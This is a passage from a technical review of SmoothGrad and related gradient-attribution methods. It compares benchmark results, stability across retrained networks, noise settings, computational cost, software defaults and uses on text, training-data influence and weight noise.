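The scores often give conflicting rankings. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked 5th of 17 on insertion but 14th on deletion. Its maps are usually speckled, so the shape of the removed region alone would predict the opposite. Integrated Gradients also ranked first on max-sensitivity but between 11th and 13th on four of the other five robustness scores. For gradient × input, the faithfulness, robustness and complexity scores agreed with each other significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. Many of these methods could look good or bad depending on which one or two scores a paper reports.

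Klein and colleagues tested whether adding SmoothGrad or VarGrad to attribution methods helps, and found "no substantial improvements" in faithfulness or robustness. Only SmoothGrad notably reduced complexity, which they attribute to more localised maps. They left both wrappers out of the main benchmark. The drop in complexity is expected from the cancellation argument, but they advise caution about their complexity scores, which rated Grad-CAM and its relatives as more complex than most methods even though their maps look more localised and less noisy.

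The paper's result conflicts with ROAR mainly over VarGrad. The paper describes ROAR as finding a general improvement from VarGrad or SmoothGrad, but in ROAR ordinary SmoothGrad made the gradient and Integrated Gradients worse, and the large gains came from VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. The paper's finding that ordinary SmoothGrad brings no substantial gain in faithfulness therefore fits ROAR reasonably well.

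ROAR tests whether a new network can still learn the labels after the top-ranked pixels are removed, whereas LATEC mostly tests whether the original network responds as the map implies. Some of LATEC's scores also use the attribution values, and VarGrad's values are variances, not slopes. For the model $f(x) = 2x$, VarGrad is zero, which implies that no change in the input will matter, so it gets a poor infidelity score. ROAR uses only the order of the pixels, so it doesn't penalize VarGrad for producing variances. VarGrad could therefore be good at finding informative regions of photographs but useless for predicting how a class score will change.

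A summary over whole groups of scores can also hide differences between base methods or between individual scores. If SmoothGrad helped the plain gradient and hurt gradient × input, or helped on insertion and hurt on deletion, the summary might show no substantial change. LATEC's result counts against a general benefit from wrapping, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for a particular method and score.

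### Expected Gradients

Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice, because it ranked among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. It extends Integrated Gradients by drawing the baseline $x'$ at random, usually from the training data, along with a random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the line to the input:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

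The attributions sum to the class score minus the average score of the baselines. Expected Gradients, LATEC's leading method, averages gradients over many different inputs, so it already does something close to what SmoothGrad does, with real pictures in place of Gaussian noise. Captum, a software library that LATEC builds on, calls the method Gradient SHAP and also lets the user add Gaussian noise to the input. With that option on, Expected Gradients includes SmoothGrad's procedure, so its rank is not evidence that averaging over noise is useless.

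The lead is less consistent than the recommendation implies. On images, Expected Gradients ranked first on insertion, but 11th on infidelity and last on all three complexity scores. On point clouds, its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, behind Guided Backprop's 5.3.

### A comparison with tuned settings

*Playing the Network Backward* reports more favourable results for SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient. It compares methods on a 50-class subset of ImageNet-S, which adds exact object outlines to ImageNet pictures. For each adjustable method, the experimenters tried several settings on 50 validation pictures, kept the one that localised objects best, and tested it on 565 other pictures. SmoothGrad used 50 copies of each picture, with noise of 10%, 15% or 20% of the input range.

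In the table, higher is better for the pointing game and the share of attribution inside the outline, and lower is better for pixel flipping and max-sensitivity. The pixel-flipping score is the area under the curve of class scores as the first 20% of pixels are removed. LRP-ε is LRP with the ε-rule.

| Network | Method | Pointing game | Share inside outline | Pixel flipping | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
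| ViT-B/16 | Plain gradient | 0.361 | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| ViT-B/16 | SmoothGrad | 0.706 | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| ViT-B/16 | LRP-ε | 0.834 | 0.592 | 6.88 | 0.486 |
| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 0.897 | 0.535 | 7.68 | 0.937 |
| VGG-16 | Plain gradient | 0.738 | 0.522 | 10.96 | 1.212 |
| VGG-16 | SmoothGrad | 0.782 | 0.533 | 9.24 | 0.641 |
| VGG-16 | LRP-ε | 0.832 | 0.613 | 8.61 | 1.173 |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.972 | 0.603 | 12.62 | 0.848 |
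| ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | 0.556 | 0.481 | 5.91 | 1.448 |
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 0.549 | 5.17 | 0.735 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP-ε | 0.775 | 0.603 | 5.14 | 1.246 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.926 | 0.553 | 5.99 | 0.916 |

SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient in every column on all three networks. The pointing-game gain was very large on ViT-B/16, a transformer, and on ResNet-50, but small on VGG-16, where the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap. SmoothGrad also roughly halved max-sensitivity everywhere, as expected from the triangle inequality.

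The pixel-flipping results are the most interesting because they are the table's only measure of faithfulness. The experimenters ranked pixels by absolute value, which avoids the problem with negative attributions that affected ROAR. Tuning may also explain part of the contrast with LATEC, whose settings were not optimised for a score. But SmoothGrad's effect on pixel flipping for VGG-16 reversed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, with 30 copies and 20% noise, SmoothGrad worsened the score from 10.7 to 11.6. In the later version, with 50 copies and 10% noise, it improved the score from 11.0 to 9.2. Other details of the evaluation also changed, so the settings may not be responsible for the difference.

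LIME has the highest score in the table on the pointing game, which measures localisation, on every network. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, however, it did worse than the plain gradient on pixel flipping, which measures faithfulness. One reason for its high pointing-game score is that LIME divided each picture into about 80 regions and gave all pixels in a region the same value. All of the roughly 600 pixels in the top region therefore tie for first place, and the pointing game counts a hit if any of them touches the object, whereas a method with a single brightest pixel gets a hit only if that pixel does.

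LRP-ε, which changes the backward pass and uses no noisy copies, beat SmoothGrad on every measure on ViT-B/16. On the other two networks, LRP-ε had better pixel-flipping scores and placed more attribution inside the outline, but it was much less stable. On ResNet-50, SmoothGrad's pointing-game score was slightly higher.

The comparison is decent evidence that a user who would otherwise look at a plain gradient should consider averaging it. It did not include a blurred gradient map, so it does not show how much of the gain a simple blur would have achieved. It also did not wrap LRP-ε or Integrated Gradients in SmoothGrad, so it does not show whether the methods that already scored better would gain anything from the wrapper.

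## Comparing maps across separately trained models

Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights are usually about equally accurate, but their attribution maps can look quite different. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, all with a validation accuracy between 87% and 89%. For each picture, they divided the size of the average gradient map by the size of the variation around it. The mean ratio was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than what the networks had in common. In some hand-picked cases, such as a golf ball, the areas highlighted in two networks' maps hardly overlapped with the average map.

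The problem also occurs in medicine. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compares glaucoma classifiers trained on different parts of a dataset. For two of the four architectures, the median correlation between the classifiers' maps was generally between 0 and 0.25.

If much of this variation is the same speckle that SmoothGrad averages away, wrapping a method in SmoothGrad should make the maps of separately trained networks more alike. Ye and Farnia (2025) studied this mathematically and experimentally in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, and concluded that SmoothGrad increases stability but reduces what they call fidelity.

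### Stability error and fidelity error

Write $A_S(x)$ for the map of input $x$ from a network trained on the dataset $S$, and $\bar A(x)$ for the average map over all possible training sets of that size and all training runs. The distance of one network's map from this average is

$$d(S,x) = \lVert A_S(x) - \bar A(x)\rVert$$

Now let $S'$ be a dataset that differs from $S$ in a single example. The stability error is the largest expected change in this distance, for any such pair of datasets and any input:

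$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}} = \sup_{S,S',x}\ \mathbb{E}\big[d(S,x) - d(S',x)\big]$$

The expectation is over the randomness of training. The definition compares each map with the average, so two very different maps that lie equally far from the average add nothing to the error. A low stability error therefore doesn't guarantee that the maps match.

The fidelity error is the largest expected distance between the smoothed map and the unsmoothed map of the same network:

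$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}}(\sigma) = \sup_{S,x}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[A_S(x+\varepsilon)] - A_S(x)\big\rVert\Big]$$

Ye and Farnia state in a footnote that "fidelity" here means closeness to the original map, so it does not measure faithfulness to the model. Any unsmoothed map has a fidelity error of zero, even if the base method ignores the network completely. In the earlier one-ReLU example of saturation, the plain gradient is zero and misses the model's only feature, yet SmoothGrad's departure from zero counts as an error.

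### What the two bounds establish

For SmoothGrad on the plain gradient, Ye and Farnia proved a bound of the form

$$\epsilon_{\text{stability}} \le U\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}$$

Here $U$ is the bound for the plain gradient, which shrinks with more training examples and grows with more training steps. $K$ depends on the sizes of the weight matrices, $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the training loss can change, and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. The bound depends on the noise level $\sigma$ because the map is an average of scores multiplied by $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$, by the smoothed-model identity. A small change in the weights changes the scores by a limited amount, and the map by at most a multiple of that amount divided by $\sigma$. The exponent makes the bound shrink more slowly than $1/\sigma$. With $\beta c = 1$, for example, halving the bound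 takes four times as much noise.

The fidelity bound goes the other way:

$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}} \le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of input features and $\Lambda$ is a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the input moves. The noise moves the input by about $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ on average, so the gradient can change by at most $\Lambda$ times that. Integrated Gradients has a similar bound with a larger constant. For stability, Ye and Farnia proved the benefit of smoothing only for the plain gradient.

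These results assume that the network is a plain stack of layers with bounded weights, that the inputs have bounded length, and that training uses stochastic gradient descent (small steps computed from one example at a time) with step sizes that shrink in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the step number. The stability proof for SmoothGrad also rescales noisy inputs that become too long, which the ordinary procedure doesn't do. The fidelity proof needs an activation function whose slope changes gradually, so it doesn't cover ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. For example, for $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 0.0001$ with $\sigma = 0.001$, the gradient is 1 and the smoothed gradient is 0.54. The error is 0.46, but the bound would allow only 0.001.

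Even where the assumptions hold, the error need not fall just because its upper bound falls as $\sigma$ grows, and the bounds here are high. For a picture with 150,528 input values between 0 and 1 and noise of 15%, $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ is about 58. If every weight matrix is allowed a norm of at least 1, as some of the supporting lemmas assume, the fidelity bound is at least 58 times the longest gradient the assumptions permit. Two gradients can never be further apart than twice that length, so the fidelity bound is uninformative at this noise level. When $\sigma$ is below $K$, the stability bound is looser than the bound for the plain gradient, and it goes to infinity as the noise goes to zero.

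The stability bound also vanishes for large $\sigma$ because the SmoothGrad map shrinks. Under the same assumptions the class score is bounded, and the identity then implies that the map shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sigma$. Two maps that are both nearly zero are close together even if their patterns differ, so a small stability error doesn't necessarily mean that the maps highlight the same pixels. For example, halving every map would halve the error without changing the ranking of the pixels.

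### Experiments on ImageNet

Measuring the stability error as defined would mean retraining a network for every replaced example. Ye and Farnia instead trained two networks on separate sets of images and measured the average distance between their maps, which takes less computation. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this distance fell steadily as $\sigma$ grew, while the distance between smoothed and unsmoothed maps rose. This measure still has the problem of shrinking maps.

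Two other measures are more informative because they depend less on scale. One is SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity score used in the randomisation tests. The other takes the 500 highest-ranked pixels in each map and divides the number of pixels that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. In the main comparison, Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on disjoint sets of 500,000 ImageNet images. They also compared ready-made networks with different training procedures or architectures, including ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional design. Each map used 100 samples with noise set to 15% of the value range, and the scores are averages over 512 test images.

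| What differs between the networks | Base method | SSIM, unwrapped | SSIM, wrapped | Top-500 overlap, unwrapped | Top-500 overlap, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Plain gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Training images | Gradient × input | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
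| Training procedure | Plain gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Training procedure | Grad-CAM | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.070 | 0.165 |
| Architecture (ResNet-50, Swin-T) | Plain gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Architecture (Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T) | Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| Architecture (Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T) | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

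Wrapping raised the overlap in all 18 comparisons that Ye and Farnia report, and SSIM in 15. This is some of the best evidence that SmoothGrad has a consistent effect on more than one base method. One exception on SSIM was Grad-CAM with different training images. The other two were for the pair of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, where SSIM stayed level for the gradient and fell for Integrated Gradients. For that pair, the wrapped maps agree better on the most important 1% of pixels but no better, or slightly worse, over the whole picture.

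The agreement is still low in absolute terms. An overlap of 0.061 corresponds to about 57 shared pixels out of 500, and 0.122 to about 109. If the top 500 pixels of both maps fell at random inside the same 5,000-pixel object, about 50 would coincide, for an overlap of 0.053. The plain gradient therefore does hardly better than two maps that agree only on where an object of that size is.

Ye and Farnia attribute Grad-CAM's high SSIM to the blocky patterns of its maps, and the drop after smoothing to cases where smoothing changed one network's map a lot but not the other's. They also describe overlaying Grad-CAM heatmaps on the photograph. If they computed SSIM on those overlays, as their settings for colour images suggest, part of the similarity comes from comparing the photograph with itself.

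As with the localisation scores, the experiment didn't include blurred copies of the unwrapped maps as a control, so it's hard to say how much of the gain depends on noisy inputs.

### Other studies of retrained networks

Other results on agreement are mixed. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients and computed the same ratio of common signal to variation, again with 30 networks per architecture:

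| Dataset and architecture | Integrated Gradients | Wrapped in SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 0.612 | 0.627 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.742 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, VGG-19 | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-101 | 0.577 | 0.470 |

Wrapping with SmoothGrad helped on the small images but made no difference or made results worse on the larger ones. To save computation, Woerl and colleagues used 10% of the validation images for Integrated Gradients but only 50 images for SmoothGrad, so the small differences could easily come from the choice of images. Every ratio in the table is below 1, so the variation was larger than the common signal with or without the wrapper.

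Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, found a clearer disadvantage for SmoothGrad. They split the training data into five parts and trained five networks, each leaving out a different part. For each picture, they compared the map from the network that had not trained on it with the maps from the others. Their first score, MeGe, is high when the maps are similar for pictures that both networks classify correctly. On 50 ImageNet classes with ResNet-50, SmoothGrad scored 0.36 and the plain gradient 0.40.

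These two numbers have a problem, however. With $\bar\delta$ for the average distance between maps, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1+\bar\delta}$$

and the distance is one minus the absolute rank correlation, which cannot exceed 1. MeGe should then never fall below 0.5, so the published values must rest on some other scaling. I would not lean on a gap of 0.04 between them.

The second score, ReCo, checks whether maps are similar even when the networks' predictions differ. If one network classifies a picture correctly and the other gets it wrong, their maps should differ more than when both are right. ReCo measures how well a single threshold on the distance separates these two kinds of pairs, from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. SmoothGrad scored 0.02 and the plain gradient 0.20, so the distance between two SmoothGrad maps carried almost no information about whether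 the networks agreed on the label. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, both methods scored 0.15. With networks built so that the output can never change faster than the input, SmoothGrad came first of seven methods with 0.90, ahead of the gradient's 0.81. How well SmoothGrad preserves meaningful differences between maps seems to depend heavily on the network.

The strongest agreement between maps comes from a study of heart recordings. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, trained ten networks for each of nine electrocardiogram diagnoses and compared twelve attribution methods. SmoothGrad maps had the highest correlation between training runs, 0.82 on average, while most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. But when they randomised all the weights of one network, the maps from SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop stayed partly correlated with the originals.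 Some of the agreement between trained networks may therefore be unrelated to what they learned.

Arends and colleagues also found evidence in SmoothGrad's favour. They replaced the 30% of data points that each method ranked highest with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus a little noise. Replacing SmoothGrad's points reduced the network's performance to chance, a larger drop than for any other method. This suggests that the stable maps did identify points the model relies on, though methods that mark continuous stretches of the signal probably have an advantage in this test, as in ROAR.

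### When agreement hides a difference

Two networks can disagree because their gradients contain meaningless speckle, or because they have learned to respond differently. SmoothGrad reduces both kinds of disagreement if they vary over distances smaller than the noise. Take two models with one input:

$$f_1(x) = x + 0.2\sin(5x), \qquad f_2(x) = x - 0.2\sin(5x)$$

At $x = 0$, the first model has a slope of 2 and the second, $f_2$, has a slope of 0. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the smoothed slopes are 1.04 and 0.96. These reflect the trend that the two models share, which may be useful to someone who wants to know how $x$ relates to the outcome in general, but the smoothed slope for $f_2$ is badly misleading for someone who needs to know why $f_2$ failed to react to a small change in this input.

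Ye and Farnia draw the same distinction between uses. A map close to the model's own gradient is more useful for finding the cause of that model's mistake, because the differences between networks are then part of the answer. Stability across networks matters more when studying a pattern in the data. Woerl and colleagues give the example of predicting a patient's response to treatment from tissue images, where the researcher uses the classifier only to learn about the tissue.

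This advice is sensible, with two reservations. For debugging, closeness to the plain gradient helps only if the plain gradient is the right measure for the question, and for a saturated feature it isn't. It is safer to change the suspicious part of the input and see how the score changes. For studying data, maps need to be stable across training runs, but that is far from sufficient. Networks trained on birds pasted onto skies would probably all highlight the sky, and their agreement would be evidence of a flaw in the dataset, not of a fact about birds.

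A researcher who mainly wants to know what many networks have in common can also average the networks' maps. Woerl and colleagues calculated that averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the ratio of signal to variation by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. This reduces differences between networks that persist on every noisy copy of the input, which SmoothGrad cannot do with a single network. However, it requires training all 30 networks, and the resulting map does not describe any one of them.

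## Cost, settings and kinds of input in practice

SmoothGrad needs no training, but it multiplies the computation required by the method it wraps. If the base method takes $m$ gradient evaluations per map, running it on $n$ noisy copies takes $nm$. Each evaluation consists of a forward pass to compute the class score and a backward pass to compute its derivatives.

| Procedure | Gradient evaluations per map |
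|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 |
| SmoothGrad on the gradient, 50 copies | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients, 25 steps | 25 |
| 15 copies around 25-step Integrated Gradients | 375 |
| 50 copies around 50-step Integrated Gradients | 2,500 |

Hooker and colleagues used 15 copies and 25 steps, or 375 evaluations per picture. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, so ROAR needed about 480 million evaluations for that one combination before any retraining began. At 10 milliseconds each, 375 evaluations take about 4 seconds and 2,500 take 25 seconds. That is tolerable for one picture, but 10,000 pictures at 2,500 evaluations each would take almost three days.

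Batching the noisy copies saves time, because a graphics processor can handle many copies at once and a single picture leaves most of it idle. Batching does not reduce the amount of arithmetic, though, so once the batch fills the processor, doubling the copies doubles the time. Memory use also grows with the batch, because the backward pass needs every copy's intermediate values. To avoid running out of memory, a program can process several small batches and keep only a running sum of the maps, plus a sum of their squares for VarGrad. The network should be in evaluation mode, since batch normalisation in training mode makes each copy's output depend on the other copies.

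Giving Integrated Gradients fewer steps saves time, but averaging over noisy copies doesn't correct the error if the steps are too coarse. Take the earlier model $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, where the correct attribution is 1. A sum that uses the slope at the end of each step gives 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.8 with 5. Averaging the 5-step version over noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.1$ still gives 0.8, because every copy has the same error. The variant that Cai and colleagues used adds fresh noise at each step, which avoids multiplying the number of steps by the number of copies.

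### Choosing the noise level and the number of copies

The usual advice on settings comes from Smilkov and colleagues (2017). Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10% to 20% kept maps sharp while preserving the structure of the picture, and they saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They illustrated noise levels with five gazelle photographs and warned that the best level depends on the image.

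SmoothGrad sets the standard deviation of its noise, $\sigma$, as a share of the range from the smallest to the largest input value. If a program takes that range from each picture, a foggy photograph with values between 0.4 and 0.6 gets a $\sigma$ of 0.02 at the 10% setting, while a high-contrast one with values between 0 and 1 gets 0.1. The two maps then describe the model smoothed by different amounts. Taking the range from the whole dataset gives every picture the same $\sigma$, but the noise is then far larger relative to contrast in the foggy picture than in the high-contrast one.

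Noise also pushes pixels outside their valid range. If black is 0, a black pixel has a negative value in half of the noisy copies. In a picture of a handwritten digit, this affects most of the image. Clipping negative values to 0 raises the average value of a black pixel, to 0.06 when $\sigma = 0.15$. If the program differentiates through the clipping step, that pixel's derivative is zero in half of the copies. If it differentiates with respect to the clipped picture, the average of the gradients is no longer the gradient of a smoothed model.

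Zhou and colleagues proposed a rule for setting the noise from the data. The user picks a distance $r$ and a confidence level, such as 90%, and sets $\sigma$ so that the noise on a pixel stays between $-r$ and $r$ with that probability. For Gaussian noise,

$$\sigma = \frac{r}{1.645}\ \text{ at 90\%}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{r}{1.960}\ \text{ at 95\%}$$

They recommend setting $r$ to the largest value in the dataset minus the mean, so that noisy values are less likely to fall outside the data's range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.45, $r$ is 0.55 and $\sigma$ is 0.33 or 0.28, well above the 2017 advice. The rule suits a pixel of average brightness, but noise still pushes a black pixel out of the valid range in half of the copies. One could scale each pixel's noise to its distance from the nearer limit, but black and white pixels would then get hardly any smoothing.

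A noise level that suits one base method may harm another. In the one-ReLU example at $x = 2$, the plain gradient is 0, and noise of $\sigma = 1$ raises it to 0.159, so the feature at least appears in the map. Integrated Gradients already gives the correct value of 1 there, and the same noise lowers it to 0.917. A user who chose $\sigma$ by looking at gradient maps should therefore choose it again after changing the base method. The choice also depends on the purpose of the map, because more noise tends to make maps more alike across networks but less like the original map.

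The program should not rescale the maps before averaging them. Suppose two noisy copies give two pixels the values (10, 2) and (0, 1). The average is (5, 1.5), so the first pixel ranks higher. If each map is first divided by its largest value, the maps become (1, 0.2) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.6), and the second pixel ranks higher. Rescaling gives copies that the model barely responds to the same influence as copies it responds to strongly. This can happen by accident because some Grad-CAM programs rescale every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before returning it.

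### The wrapper in software

Three widely used libraries offer SmoothGrad in different forms. The table lists their settings in releases from the early 2020s, and later releases may differ.

| Software | How the user applies SmoothGrad | How it combines the maps | Default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, NoiseTunnel | Creates an attribution method and passes it to NoiseTunnel | Mean, mean of squares or variance | Mean of 5 copies, $\sigma$ = 1 |
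| Google PAIR's saliency library | Calls a smoothing function that the library's attribution methods share | Mean of squares or mean | Mean of squares of 25 copies, $\sigma$ = 15% of the picture's range |
| SHAP, gradient explainer | Sets a local-smoothing value | Mean, within Expected Gradients | No noise |

NoiseTunnel is the closest to a general wrapper. SHAP's explainer adds noise only to its own version of Expected Gradients, so a user cannot apply it to another base method.

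The defaults in Captum and PAIR can produce very different maps. Captum's default $\sigma$ is 1, in the units of the network's input. For pixels between 0 and 1, that is 100% of the range, and the noise would hide the picture. Many ImageNet networks take pixels that the program has already divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225, so the same $\sigma$ is only about 22% of the original range. PAIR's default computes SmoothGrad-Squared instead of the ordinary average. For another researcher to reproduce a SmoothGrad map, a paper therefore needs to give the base method, $\sigma$ and its units, the number of noisy copies, and whether the program averaged values or squares.

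### From pixels to tokens

For text, SmoothGrad adds noise to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Unlike a noisy photograph, which is still an image, a noisy embedding usually corresponds to no token, so the model never receives such an input in training or from a user. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, since most points between its baseline and an embedding are not tokens either.

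The 2017 advice on noise levels doesn't transfer to embeddings, because they have no natural limits like black and white for pixels. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, represents each token as an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Suppose most of these lie around ±0.02 but a few extreme ones reach ±0.2. Noise of 10% of the range then has a $\sigma$ of 0.04, which makes the noise vector about twice as long as the embedding.

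The result also has one number per embedding entry, but a user wants one per token. Summing a token's entries gives the same score before or after averaging over the noisy copies, but taking their norm generally doesn't, because the norm, like the absolute value, is nonlinear.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, compared SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients by using the attributions to steer a language model, which means adding a vector to its internal activations while it writes. To build the vector, they found the three tokens that most favoured a good answer over a bad one, and the three that most favoured the bad one. They replaced each group with a neutral input, recorded how the activations changed, and combined the changes over 50 examples. Steering should work better if the attribution method picks the right tokens. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct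 on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), toxic language (Toxigen) and keeping to a misleading text (FaithEval).

| How the tokens were chosen | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 | 50.08 |
| At random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad on the gradient | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 | 58.17 |
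| Integrated Gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 | 59.75 |

SmoothGrad improved on the plain gradient on all three tasks and closed almost two thirds of the gap between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. This is good evidence for wrapping the gradient, because the measure is a practical result rather than how a map looks. Integrated Gradients still did better on average with only five steps, so SmoothGrad with more than five copies would have needed more computation for a worse average result. Nguyen and colleagues did not try SmoothGrad around Integrated Gradients.

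The comparison may also favour Integrated Gradients for a reason unrelated to smoothing. They score a token by summing the entries of its attribution. For Integrated Gradients, this sum is the token's contribution relative to the baseline, but for a gradient it is the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same small amount, which has no particular meaning. If they also summed the entries for the gradient methods, multiplying each gradient by the embedding first might have narrowed the gap. They also describe Integrated Gradients as the most reliable choice for vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, but this comparison covers only text.

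In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) use the combination that *GRAINS* leaves out, SmoothGrad around Integrated Gradients. They used language models' internal activations to predict brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and asked which words mattered for that prediction and which for predicting the next word. Their main results use Integrated Gradients alone, with 20 steps. As a check, they added Captum's SmoothGrad, but used only 5 copies with 5 steps each to keep the computation feasible. This needs 25 evaluations instead of 20, whereas 50 copies of the original calculation would need 1,000.

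The main findings held. Brain prediction and next-word prediction relied on largely different words, and next-word prediction concentrated on the start and end of the text. However, in Llama-3.2-1B, importance for brain prediction rose and fell repeatedly along the text with Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, but not with SmoothGrad. Proietti and colleagues explain that SmoothGrad suppresses rapid fluctuations, and they take the pattern's absence as a sign that it depends on the particular text.

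That explanation does not separate variation between noisy copies of the input from variation along the text. SmoothGrad averages each token's attribution over noisy embeddings, not over neighbouring tokens, so the averaging would not directly remove a wave along the text. The noise may have changed the model's behaviour enough to remove the wave, or five copies may have been too few to reveal it. There is better evidence in the same study, since the pattern was also absent with plain Integrated Gradients on a different set of stories.

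### Maps of training-data influence

SmoothGrad can also wrap methods that explain something other than a class score. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a method that maps which parts of a training picture influenced the model's prediction on a test picture. For each picture, the method computes the gradient of the loss (the error that training reduces) with respect to the network's weights. It then scores the training picture by the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is high if a training step on one picture would also help with the other. The map is the derivative of this score with respect to the training picture's pixels, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of that picture. The paper's illustrations use 10% noise and 50 copies.

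To test the maps, the experimenters kept only the highest-ranked pixels of a CIFAR-10 training picture, replaced the others with the mean colour, and trained the network for one more step on the result. They then measured the change in the loss on the test picture. They used 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures, and set SmoothGrad to 5% noise and 30 copies. Keeping the top 20% of the pixels lowered the loss by 0.078, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The top pixels did better than random ones at every level from 10% to 60%, but at 70% the difference could have been due to chance. The smoothed maps therefore contain information about influence, but the test didn't compare them with unsmoothed maps, so it doesn't show that SmoothGrad contributed to this result.

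The mathematical justification is also weaker here than for class scores, because the averaged influence map is not, in general, the gradient of a smoothed influence score. The influence score has jumps, and averaging its slopes misses them, as with the step function earlier. For example, the derivative of $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b)$ with respect to the bias $b$ is 0 while the unit is off and 1 when it is on, so a score built from such derivatives jumps whenever a unit switches.

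### Noise in the weights

NoiseGrad perturbs the model's weights instead of the input. In Zhou and colleagues' formulation, it multiplies each weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the gradient at the clean input, and averages the gradients over many perturbed models. The result is the gradient of the average output of those models. FusionGrad perturbs both the weights and the input, averaging over noisy inputs within each perturbed model.

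Noise in the weights and noise in the input smooth different things. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ with $w = 1$ and $x = 0.5$, SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ gives 0.691, because some noisy copies of the input fall below zero, where the gradient is 0. NoiseGrad multiplies the weight by numbers close to 1, which leaves the ReLU's corner at zero, so it gives 1 for any positive $x$. In a unit with a bias, noise in the weights does move the corner.

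Using NoiseGrad requires the ability to change the model's weights. It is also harder to batch than SmoothGrad, because the copies of an input in an ordinary batch share one set of weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest about 50 samples for each kind of noise, so FusionGrad on the plain gradient takes about 2,500 evaluations. They also warn that even slight noise in the higher layers of a large model can cause numerical errors.

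In tests on ImageNet pictures, the localisation score was 0.641 for the plain gradient, 0.686 with NoiseGrad, 0.704 with SmoothGrad and 0.709 with FusionGrad. FusionGrad's lead of 0.005 over SmoothGrad is a small gain for fifty times the computation. FusionGrad also spread the attribution over many more pixels, with a sparseness score of 0.328 compared with 0.520 for SmoothGrad and 0.559 for the plain gradient.

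### Softening the gates

Another approach tries to get the effect of averaging from a single backward pass. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, introduced a family of methods called Semantic Pullbacks. Their basic method, SoftPullback, replaces the on-or-off test at each ReLU in the backward pass with multiplication by a number between 0 and 1, for example

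$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\tau}\right)$$

where $z$ is the sum that entered the unit, $\tau$ sets the softness, and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below the given value. If noise made $z$ fluctuate with standard deviation $\tau$, this would be the probability that the unit is on. They soften max-pooling in a similar way and leave the forward pass unchanged.

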